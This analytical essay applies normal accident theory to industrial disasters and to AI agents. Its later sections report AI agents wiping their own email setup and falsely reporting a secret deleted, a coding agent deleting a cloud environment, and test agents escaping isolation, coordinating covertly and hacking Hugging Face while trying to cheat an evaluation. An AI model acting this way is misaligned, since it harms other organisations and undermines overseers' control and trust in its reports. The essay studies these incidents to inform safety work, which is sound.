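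Perrow calls the shifting of risk onto the public the "socialization of risk". He describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders, employed fewer property inspectors, and required them to approve risky buildings to bring in more premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but the trading profits more than covered the company's losses, and the public bore the rest of the cost.

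He uses such cases to explain component failure accidents, which he considers preventable. In the purest kind of normal accident, he writes, there is no pressure to produce and nobody does anything seriously wrong. But he accepts that pressure to produce causes more of the small failures that can interact. For example, if hurried maintenance raises the share of time each part is out of order from 1 percent to 2 percent, any two independent parts are out of order together four times as often. Removing the pressure would reverse this increase but would not eliminate the risk.

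### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed a fuller account of how incentives lead to accidents. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within three boundaries. Crossing the first puts the organization out of business, crossing the second gives its staff an unacceptable workload, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

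Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for easier methods to avoid an unacceptable workload. Both pressures move the organization toward the limit of safe performance. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures turn these variations into a steady drift toward that limit. Safety campaigns push in the other direction, but only for as long as they continue.

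The drift can go unnoticed because hazardous systems usually have several safeguards. If one department weakens a safeguard, the other safeguards still prevent an accident, so nothing seems to change. Rasmussen therefore expects safeguards to decay wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates.

One of his examples is the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers made the ship less stable, while time pressure and a transfer to a different port affected how the crew docked and departed. Everyone was trying to save money in their own part of the operation, and nobody could easily see how these decisions combined.

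Rasmussen concludes from court reports that pressure to cut costs had moved whole organizations toward disaster before this accident, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England. He finds that these accidents did not come from independent failures that happened to coincide. If he is right, cost pressure can weaken several safeguards at once, like a common-mode failure, and the final trigger is unimportant. Suppose an organization has drifted so far that any of 20 slips could cause an accident, and each has a 5 percent chance of happening in a year. Preventing one of them reduces the yearly chance of an accident only from 64 percent to 62 percent.

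Drift does not require anyone to shift risk onto others, although the model appears to support the reduction to incentives. Suppose that once a year a company faces a hazard that will cost it $1 billion unless at least one of three safeguards works. A different department maintains each safeguard, and each fails independently 1 percent of the time, so the chance of an accident is one in a million. A department can save $50,000 a year by letting its safeguard fail 10 percent of the time. If the other two still fail only 1 percent of the time, this adds just $9,000 a year to the expected loss, so the change looks worthwhile even to a manager who would have to pay for the whole accident.

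If all three managers reason this way, the chance of an accident rises to one in a thousand. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, while the total saving is $150,000. A manager who knew that even one of the other safeguards had already weakened would have refused to weaken another. Cost pressure started the drift, but the drift became dangerous because the company had divided the safeguards among departments that did not know what the others were doing.

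Rasmussen's remedy fits this mixed diagnosis. He recommends showing people where the boundary of safe operation is and letting them learn to cope with it. He is less hopeful about simply widening the safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Showing them the boundary gives them knowledge, but in some industries they would also need an incentive to respect it. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, for example, he reports that competition neutralized insurers and national authorities, and that shipowners influenced the societies that certify ships.

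### Interests inside organizations

Scott Sagan's version of the theory seems even closer to an incentive explanation. *More Will Be Worse* says that politics inside organizations is necessary to explain both why people build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little about safety. Some leaders may put safety first, while others care more about production, the size of their unit or their own careers. A unit may favor extra safeguards because they bring it more resources and autonomy. After an accident, senior officials have reason to blame the operator, since firing him or her usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. When investigators examined the unsafe missile arrangements at Malmstrom after the Cuban crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning about the arrangements.

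Hopkins's objection that an appeal to interest groups and power replaces Perrow's theory applies here. A defender of Perrow can answer that many of these interests come from the organization's structure. Sagan quotes Perrow's view that conflict in organizations comes from "organizational characteristics rather than from the characteristics of individuals". Sales and production departments quarrel in all firms, whoever works in them. A company may therefore change what the managers of the two departments want by reorganizing the departments, without hiring new managers.

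So incentives and structure can each explain the other. Tracing the causes one step further back does not show which is more basic, because a critic can always take another step. Hopkins still has a point, because if Perrow's supporters count every conflict of interest as part of the structure, then structure is no longer an alternative to incentives. For the intervention test, a change in what people stand to gain or lose has to count as a change in incentives, even when a reorganization causes it.

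### The disasters Perrow excluded

Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill or *Challenger* as normal accidents. He wrote that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in all four cases and that all were clearly avoidable. This does not mean that bad incentives caused them, since people also make mistakes out of ignorance. According to Vaughan, NASA's managers sincerely believed that *Challenger* was safe to launch.

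Perrow was more definite about motives in the financial crisis of 2008. Several commentators had used his theory to explain the crisis, because banks and markets were complex and tightly coupled. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, for example, calls it a systems accident in which byproducts of innovations, rather than failures, interacted. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) agreed that the financial system had these characteristics but denied that they caused the crisis. He argued that key people had known they were exposing their firms, clients and society to great risks, and that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive.

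Perrow also argued that financial leaders had shaped the ideology to serve their own ends, and were not victims of a mistaken ideology that everyone shared. His evidence, which he calls anecdotal, concerns what these people knew and did. It does not rule out a mixed explanation, since a banker may know a loan is reckless without knowing how its failure would affect banks elsewhere.

Few famous disasters remain once these cases are excluded. Perrow's list of normal accidents includes Three Mile Island, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and various chemical, aircraft and marine accidents. Some killed people, but he considered none of them catastrophic. Hopkins concludes that the theory has very limited policy relevance.

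The lack of a catastrophe that was a normal accident is weak evidence against the theory. Perrow excluded at least seven famous disasters from the category, including Fukushima, BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the financial crisis. He had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of accidents at US nuclear plants were normal. If the same share applied to famous disasters, the chance that none of the seven was normal would be between 48 and 70 percent.

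Perrow also argued that catastrophes of any kind are hard to produce. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because the other conditions at Bhopal were missing. For thousands to die, a plant must release a large amount of poison while the wind blows toward people who live nearby and have had no warning. A normal accident may have done little damage only because it lacked conditions like these.

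Still, the exclusions affect when the theory is useful. If ordinary mistakes and reckless choices cause most disasters, better management and stronger incentives should prevent most of them, and a government with a limited budget should usually start with those. Normal accidents become more important once ordinary accidents are rare, or where even one catastrophe would be unacceptable.

By Perrow's strict standard, his main example, Three Mile Island, should not count as a normal accident either. He writes that people at all levels of the company that ran the plant "did not appear to have tried very hard" to prevent accidents. But he argues that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had tried.

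This is a better standard, because it depends on what greater effort would have achieved. If a single careless act ruled an accident out, almost no accident would count as normal, since investigators can nearly always find such an act. But Perrow would have to apply the same standard to the disasters he excluded. Better management would probably have prevented the gas leak at Bhopal that night, but it might not have prevented every such leak in similar plants over a century.

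### Disasters without a profit motive

The incentive explanation fits nuclear weapons less well than it fits banks. Bomber crews, missile crews and their commanders would probably have died in an accidental nuclear war, along with many of their families, so the threat of a fine or demotion could have added little to their incentive to prevent one.

Someone who shares a risk bears only part of it, though. If a war would kill 100 million people, a general who cares only about himself and four relatives takes account of one twenty-millionth of the deaths. He might accept a small increase in the risk of war to give his command a larger role. Incentives may therefore help explain long-standing arrangements, such as SAC's wish to control its own source of warning, but they explain little about the errors people made on the day.

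Perrow discusses another military case, which Scott Snook studied in detail. Two US fighters shot down two helicopters carrying officials on a UN peacekeeping mission. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighter pilots had challenged them by radio and flown past once to look. The shootdown resulted from many small mistakes combined with poor coordination between organizations. Nobody stood to gain from it, and more than 1,000 earlier flights had gone well.

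In *Organizational Risks* (2023), part of an overview of catastrophic risks from AI, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make the broader argument that catastrophes can happen even without competitive pressure or malicious people. One of their examples is a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk that accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. They attribute the release to a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and note that the state-run facility faced no significant competition. They make similar claims about Chernobyl and about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which happened after the space race had largely faded.

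These cases show that disasters can happen without business rivals, but they don't show that the people involved had good incentives. State employees also have superiors to please and targets to meet. According to the same work, keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety at NASA. Dulac and colleagues quote an account in which the shuttle program's need for funding led to more frequent launches, which left less time for maintenance and testing.

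Rasmussen goes too far when he includes Chernobyl among accidents caused by an aggressive, competitive environment, because a Soviet power station had no competitors in the ordinary sense. The pressure toward less effort that he describes could still have operated there.

Sverdlovsk also gives Perrow little direct support. If poor maintenance let the spores escape along a path engineers could have anticipated, the release was a component failure accident. It is evidence against the claim that competition causes all disasters, but not evidence that interacting failures cause some of them.

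### Other ways to classify disasters

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins study disasters that leaders had enough information to foresee. They divide the causes into cognitive, organizational and political ones. People may give too little weight to the future, departments may fail to combine what they know, and groups that would lose from prevention may lobby against it.

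These categories resemble ignorance, structure and incentives, but they do not match exactly. Cognitive causes, for example, include misjudging facts that people already have. A predictable surprise is almost the opposite of a normal accident, because someone could have pieced together the warning in time. Bazerman and Watkins give good reasons to treat organization as a separate cause, but their organizational failures are closer to Turner's scattered information than to Perrow's unforeseen interactions.

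Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg also classify extinction risks by origin, separating natural catastrophes from human ones and accidents from deliberate harm. An accident in this sense need not have a structural cause. If a deadly virus escaped from a laboratory, it would be an accident whether the staff had misunderstood the virus, the director had saved money on air filters, or several small failures had interacted. The category helps planners decide whether to deter attackers, but they still need to know which kind of accident they are trying to prevent.

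Analysts can also examine an accident from several perspectives instead of placing it in a single category. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats Perrow's theory as one of six perspectives and applies it to the Åsta train collision and a blowout at the Snorre A oil platform. Using several perspectives helps investigators find causes but does not show which ones were decisive.

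### The intervention test on four cases

The intervention test addresses that question. The table applies it to the core damage at Three Mile Island, the loss of *Challenger*, the danger from the armed bomber over Thule, and the false alarm of November 1979. The entries are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Case | More knowledge | Different incentives | Different arrangement |
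|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Probably enough, since the manufacturer's engineers already knew the danger of cutting the cooling water too early | Uncertain, since they might have sped up the warning but would not have revealed the stuck valve | Probably enough, for example a reactor that gave operators more time |
| *Challenger* | Probably enough, since the full flight history linked the damage to cold weather | Possibly enough, if managers under less pressure had accepted the engineers' advice | Probably enough, for example a rule that engineers must consent to a launch |
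| Thule | Uncertain, since headquarters had not imagined the danger but SAC planned similar flights even after the crash | Possibly enough, since SAC wanted to control its own source of warning | Enough, for example an unarmed plane |
| 1979 false alarm | Enough if someone had known that the test computer was connected to the live system | Unlikely to help, since nobody gained from the mistaken connection | Enough, for example a separate computer for tests |

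A different arrangement would probably have worked in all four cases, but this is weaker support for Perrow than it looks because some rearrangement could prevent almost any accident. The case for a structural cause is strongest where the other two remedies would have done little, and the 1979 alarm comes closest to this. The missing knowledge was a single fact about the wiring, whereas a separate test computer would have protected against similar mistakes that nobody had thought of. *Challenger* is the weakest case for a purely structural cause because all three remedies might have worked.

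Thule is the hardest case to classify. Before the crash, ignorance of the danger could reasonably explain why SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over the base. But *More Will Be Worse* reports that after civilian officials canceled the airborne alerts in 1968, SAC kept planning to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises, even though it now knew that one could crash there. This suggests that knowledge alone would not have prevented the flights, although we cannot tell whether the reason was SAC's interests, its routines or a sincere belief that the warning the flights provided was worth the risk.

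When any of several changes would have prevented a disaster, the causes do not have shares that add up to 100 percent, so nobody can say that incentives caused 40 percent of the *Challenger* accident and ignorance the rest. By contrast, in the drifting organizations Rasmussen describes, preventing any single slip would barely have reduced the risk, so the test must involve larger changes, such as a different budget or better information about all the safeguards.

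The causes people emphasize also depend on their aims. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins 2003) examines the inquiry into the explosion at Esso's plant at Longford. The parties emphasized different causes, and Hopkins identified three principles behind their choices: self-interest, preventing future accidents and legal liability. An engineer trying to prevent another explosion and a lawyer trying to establish liability may name different causes even if both are right about the facts. Hindsight also makes it harder to judge causes. Perrow gives the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas leak and an accident waiting to happen afterward.

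## How AI-run systems could make normal accidents more likely

In the systems Perrow studied, people made most of the decisions during an accident. Companies and armed forces now hand some of those decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Many use AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email accounts, databases and command lines. Under Perrow's theory, a hazardous system will have more normal accidents if agents make it more interactively complex or more tightly coupled.

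Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, applied the theory to AI, drawing partly on Paul Scharre's 2016 work on the risks of autonomous weapons. He concluded that many AI applications may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart and added two dimensions, availability and incompleteness. AI is widely available, since almost anyone can obtain a model, whereas very few people can build a reactor. It is incomplete in that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy.

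### Learned behavior and unplanned interactions

Developers train a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until it performs well. Programmers can in principle read the rules they write for ordinary software, but nobody can reliably tell from a network's numbers how it will respond to a new input. Maas argues that this opacity makes accidents harder to foresee and to reconstruct. It may also hide near misses, because operators may not know what one would look like. AI systems have ordinary bugs too, and Maas cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code.

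An opaque part does not by itself make a system interactively complex. Bianchi and colleagues point to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but Perrow cared about how parts can affect each other, not how many there are. A model that only sorts photographs may be a single unreliable component whose mistakes have predictable consequences. Opacity matters more when the model controls other equipment, because operators must then infer the state of the system from indirect signs, as they did at Three Mile Island.

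Older machine translation programs worked in several steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before the next one used it. In newer programs, a single network does the whole job, so engineers have no intermediate results to check.

Agents from different companies can also interact in unplanned ways. Each company can test its own agent but can't easily test it with everyone else's. If 20 companies each release one agent, there are 190 possible pairs, and updating either agent can change how a pair behaves. Maas's most extreme example is a "flash war", in which rival military systems escalate a conflict through unexpected interactions, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in financial markets.

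*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) proposes a way to draw the connections between agents, people and conventional software. It assumes that systems with similar structures have similar risks. Perrow's chart depends on much the same assumption, and researchers would have to check both against actual accidents.

### Faster than people can review

In January 2023, Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI was complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems fed one model's output directly into another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it has for agents, which can act on files, accounts and other programs without waiting for a person to carry out their suggestions.

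A faster system makes more mistakes in the same time even if its error rate per action stays the same. If one action in 10,000 does damage, a clerk who takes 100 actions a day causes damage about once every 100 days, while an agent that takes 100,000 does so ten times a day. Speed also leaves less time to contain each mistake. If an agent acts ten times a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge an action, the agent takes 300 more actions in the meantime.

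Maas recognizes exceptions, such as a court that consults an algorithm about sentencing but still works slowly enough that its staff can notice errors. Designers can also add slack. For a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, Bianchi and colleagues suggest a screen where the user confirms each operation. But in trading, cyber conflict and war, whoever acts faster has an advantage, and Maas expects competition to make the risks worse. The coupling would then come partly from incentives, and a rule that slowed every competitor equally might loosen it.

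Recent work has used Perrow's theory mainly to choose safety methods. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates risks that follow a linear path from those that arise through interactions. It recommends traditional risk management for the first kind and Leveson's hazard analysis for the second. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many AI safety methods confuse making a system safer with making it work better. Leveson makes the same distinction between safety and reliability, which matters here because a more accurate model can still take part in a harmful interaction.

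### What a human approver adds

Requiring a person to approve each dangerous action can be a weak safeguard. One example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer that used ordinary software, not AI. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to an electron beam within seconds. The software mishandled the quick correction, and the machine gave the patient a huge overdose. It then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested the dose had been too small. The operator pressed a key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

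The operator could have refused to proceed but had little reason to. Error messages were common and usually harmless, and staff at one clinic saw about 40 on some days. Her only reading came from the faulty machine, and neither the video monitor nor the intercom to the treatment room was working. An older model had a similar software fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

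Soldiers have made the same kind of mistake. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, report that crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. The crews made the final decision to fire, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators blamed automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's own judgment to a machine. In flight simulators, too, people using very good but imperfect automation tend to miss problems it doesn't flag.

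People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made mistakes. If an approver rejects too many safe actions, managers may remove the approval step.

How much an approver helps depends on the other safeguards in place. Suppose an interlock blocks 95 percent of dangerous actions and a tired approver independently blocks 20 percent. Adding the approver to the interlock reduces the share of dangerous actions that get through from 5 percent to 4 percent. Replacing the interlock with the approver raises that share to 80 percent. Approvers can do much better if they have their own source of information, enough time to use it, and few enough requests to consider each one properly. A second AI model could review actions faster, but it might share the first model's errors.

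### Six agents in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents fail when they have real tools and deal with many people. They ran six agents, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, long-term memory, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail.

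In one case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an AI agent owned by someone else, asked it to keep the password secret, and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher kept pressing, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the setup. Much like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, the agent's report reflected the command it had carried out rather than the state of the mailbox.

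The agent later posted its account of the episode on a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

The email case resembles a small normal accident. A missing tool, a request from someone without authority, and a gap between the local setup and the provider's server combined to produce a result that nobody wanted. Other cases were simpler. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it, a failure that a designer could have anticipated.

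Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause failures, and the agents had few restrictions. The agents resisted several attacks. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study is weak evidence about what agents do at full speed without supervision.

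### The Amazon outage

In a disputed case from ordinary business use, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, went down for 13 hours in December 2025, the Financial Times reported, according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on.

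Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief, affected only a service for tracking cloud spending in one of 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts.

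The Decoder reports that an AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If the December outage was foreseeable, it was not a normal accident. Amazon's version also implies this, because engineers can easily anticipate that a tool with too much access might delete something important.

The two sides disagree about which part failed, but either narrower access or a more cautious agent might have prevented the outage. Amazon's fixes include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which adds a human check. The limited damage fits Perrow's theory, because other cloud services can keep running when a spending tracker stops.

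### The attack on Hugging Face

A much more serious incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone explain in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in commercial products because it expected the agents to stay inside isolated test environments.

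METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, investigated the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents had collaborated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). The agents were in separate environments and could not have interacted if the isolation had worked.

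OpenAI had several warnings. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company let the evaluation run. The agents also used one internal service heavily enough to cause an outage. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that this prompted a security investigation, but that OpenAI did not yet understand the full scale of the problem.

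Responsibility for noticing the attack on Hugging Face was split between that company and OpenAI. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* gives a timeline based on reporting by Reuters. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, blaming an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI's employees found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the companies did not speak until about 20 July. Until then, Hugging Face had evidence of the attack without OpenAI's evidence of its source.

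The agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them, while the agents did much of the work of the attack within 13 hours. Fifteen people could have read everything in 13 hours, so human review was possible. But OpenAI would have needed reviewers in place beforehand, and by default it did not monitor the system that ran such tests.

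This was arguably a normal accident because several weaknesses combined. OpenAI had turned off safeguards because it trusted the isolation, and had left the tests largely unwatched. It had also trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. Each choice might have done little harm alone, but together they let hundreds of agents attack another company before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

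OpenAI's own report supports a different explanation, that precautions were neglected. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. According to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, the report also claims that the monitoring OpenAI was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Staff had already noticed the agents on the internet in May.

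Others mostly blame misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers do not want. The agents were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat its problem as mostly ordinary.

If misaligned models were the main cause, the incident differs from anything on Perrow's list, because agents that search for weaknesses can combine small failures on purpose, whereas in a normal accident they coincide by chance. Suppose one of 1,000 combinations of weaknesses defeats a system's safeguards. If one combination occurs at random each day, the dangerous one takes an average of 1,000 days to appear. Agents that try 100 new combinations a day will find it within ten days. Engineers who calculate the risk as if failures were random would badly underestimate it.

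This was not a normal accident by Perrow's strict criterion, which requires that everyone tries very hard to play safe. Staff knew more than six weeks before the breach that isolation had failed, but the tests continued. Neglected precautions are therefore the best-supported explanation of why nobody stopped the attack, although misalignment explains why it began.

Perrow's other standard is whether an accident would eventually have happened however hard people tried to prevent it. An anonymous OpenAI employee seemed to think so, telling *TIME* that nobody can patch everything "a creative AI can do". Better monitoring would probably have prevented this breach, but one incident is not enough to tell how many others it would prevent.

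### Normalization of deviance in AI companies

OpenAI's decision to continue testing after May resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying with damaged O-rings. In September 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues) argued that AI companies are subject to the same gradual acceptance of warning signs that Vaughan found at NASA.

They identify four mechanisms behind it: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and weakening independent oversight. They illustrate these with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In the Boeing case, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had expanded the software's authority during development, and its own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation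 Administration.

Barkett and colleagues find that each mechanism has a parallel in AI. Companies compete to release models first, and treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Safety researchers may lack the authority to change release decisions, and several have resigned publicly. Companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft.

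This evidence is mostly analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Perrow's objection to Turner applies here too, because companies that never had a disaster may have faced the same pressures. The parallels are also loose, because an engineer can measure how deeply gas has eroded an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly.

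AI companies also differ from NASA in ways that could protect them. Many employ large safety teams and discuss the dangers of their products openly. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough if the organization stays the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify. They also acknowledge that resignations and revised policies are consistent with both drift toward failure and companies learning under difficult conditions.

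Barkett and colleagues suggest a test, which they leave to future work, for whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. Researchers could compare successive versions of the company's safety policies with the events that came before each change. The policies should change after new safety information if the company is learning, and become more permissive after moves by competitors if it is normalizing deviance.

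The Hugging Face incident provides some direct evidence, but it is mixed. Letting the tests run after May looks like accepting a warning sign. But the employee who spoke to *TIME* said that staff always tried to fix such escapes, and OpenAI had stopped another internal deployment that escaped its test environment. To show normalization, researchers would need records of how staff interpreted each escape and whether their standards loosened over time, as Vaughan had for the O-rings.

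### Nuclear warning and command

These mistakes would be most dangerous in nuclear forces, which have used automation for decades. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues worried about the effects of automating these forces further. They wrote mainly about older programs that follow fixed rules, because they thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations and expected cautious governments to adopt it slowly.

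They argue that automation tightens coupling by speeding up actions and leaving people less opportunity to intervene. After the Cold War, for example, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other, but each could reportedly restore the old targets within about ten seconds. Russian missiles would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan, so even an accidental launch could start a war.

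Automation can also mislead the people meant to check it. When Stanislav Petrov received the false alarm of 1983, his screen showed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a screen showing only that a flash had been detected would have been less likely to encourage automation bias. But Petrov would then have needed time to interpret the signal.

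Soviet leaders also relied on a computer program called VRYAN, which compared the two sides' strength and was meant to warn when the Soviet Union needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched their leaders' fears of an American attack, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. Modern machine learning would not remove this problem, because it learns from examples and there are none of preparations for a preemptive nuclear attack. A model could detect unusual behavior by an adversary, but could not reliably determine what the adversary intended.

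Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their arsenals could survive a first strike to accept the most risk. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter that would give officers in a bunker the authority to launch if it detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the military leadership. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was and whether it ever entered service. Former officers said it was meant to let Soviet leaders wait during an ambiguous warning, confident that retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter might therefore have given leaders more time while also adding a new way for war to start by accident.

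Better automation could also reduce false alarms, but automation bias might cancel the benefit. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and officers believe 1 percent of them, or one a century. A better system produces only one every ten years, but officers trust it more and believe 20 percent of its false alarms. They would then believe two false alarms a century instead of one.

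In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US-Chinese statement is narrower because it does not mention the warnings on which a leader would base that decision. Russia joined neither statement.

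Neither commitment is a treaty or provides for inspections. Verification would be difficult anyway. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state that had automated its retaliation would struggle to prove it to an adversary, because the automation is software. A state that had kept humans in control would also struggle to prove it.

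## How AI could make normal accidents rarer

AI agents' speed makes them dangerous in a tightly coupled system, but it could also help people prevent normal accidents. AI might find hidden defects before a system goes into use, read more near-miss reports than any staff could, diagnose faults while there is still time to act, and make simpler designs cheaper. The largest published results are counts of flaws found in software, which don't measure how many accidents were prevented.

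### Finding defects and interactions before use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for security flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model rated 6,202 flaws there as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious.

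Outsiders cannot check most of this count. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic says it is withholding them because attackers could use them before users have installed fixes.

Fixing even minor defects leaves fewer that could combine into a normal accident. If a system has 100 defects, fixing half of them cuts the number of pairs that could interact from 4,950 to 1,225, a reduction of about three quarters.

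AI can also find some interactions directly. NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects over two months. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) explains that in 4,141 of these cases, one program could reach a flaw in another program's code. NOVA confirmed 2,776 of them with a working attack. Traditional tools feed a program malformed data until it crashes, but 92 percent of NOVA's findings were of kinds those tools handle poorly, such as a missing check on who may open a file. The company has not named the projects or published the flaws, so these figures are hard to verify too.

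Software can also fail because its specification is unclear. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write many versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Some versions failed because the specification didn't make clear how to measure an angle. Engineers could use disagreements between versions to find ambiguous requirements before anyone relies on the software. This method is less likely to reveal something the specification leaves out, such as the false signal from the Mars Polar Lander's legs, because every version may share the omission.

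Developers still have to fix the flaws that AI finds. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, developers had fixed 75. Anthropic notes that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but also that some developers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives a later total of 97 repairs for 1,596 reports, counting flaws of every severity. Security reports and inquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

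AI may also speed up repairs. OpenAI claims that its model found and patched nearly 1,000 security problems in the core of the Linux operating system (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*).

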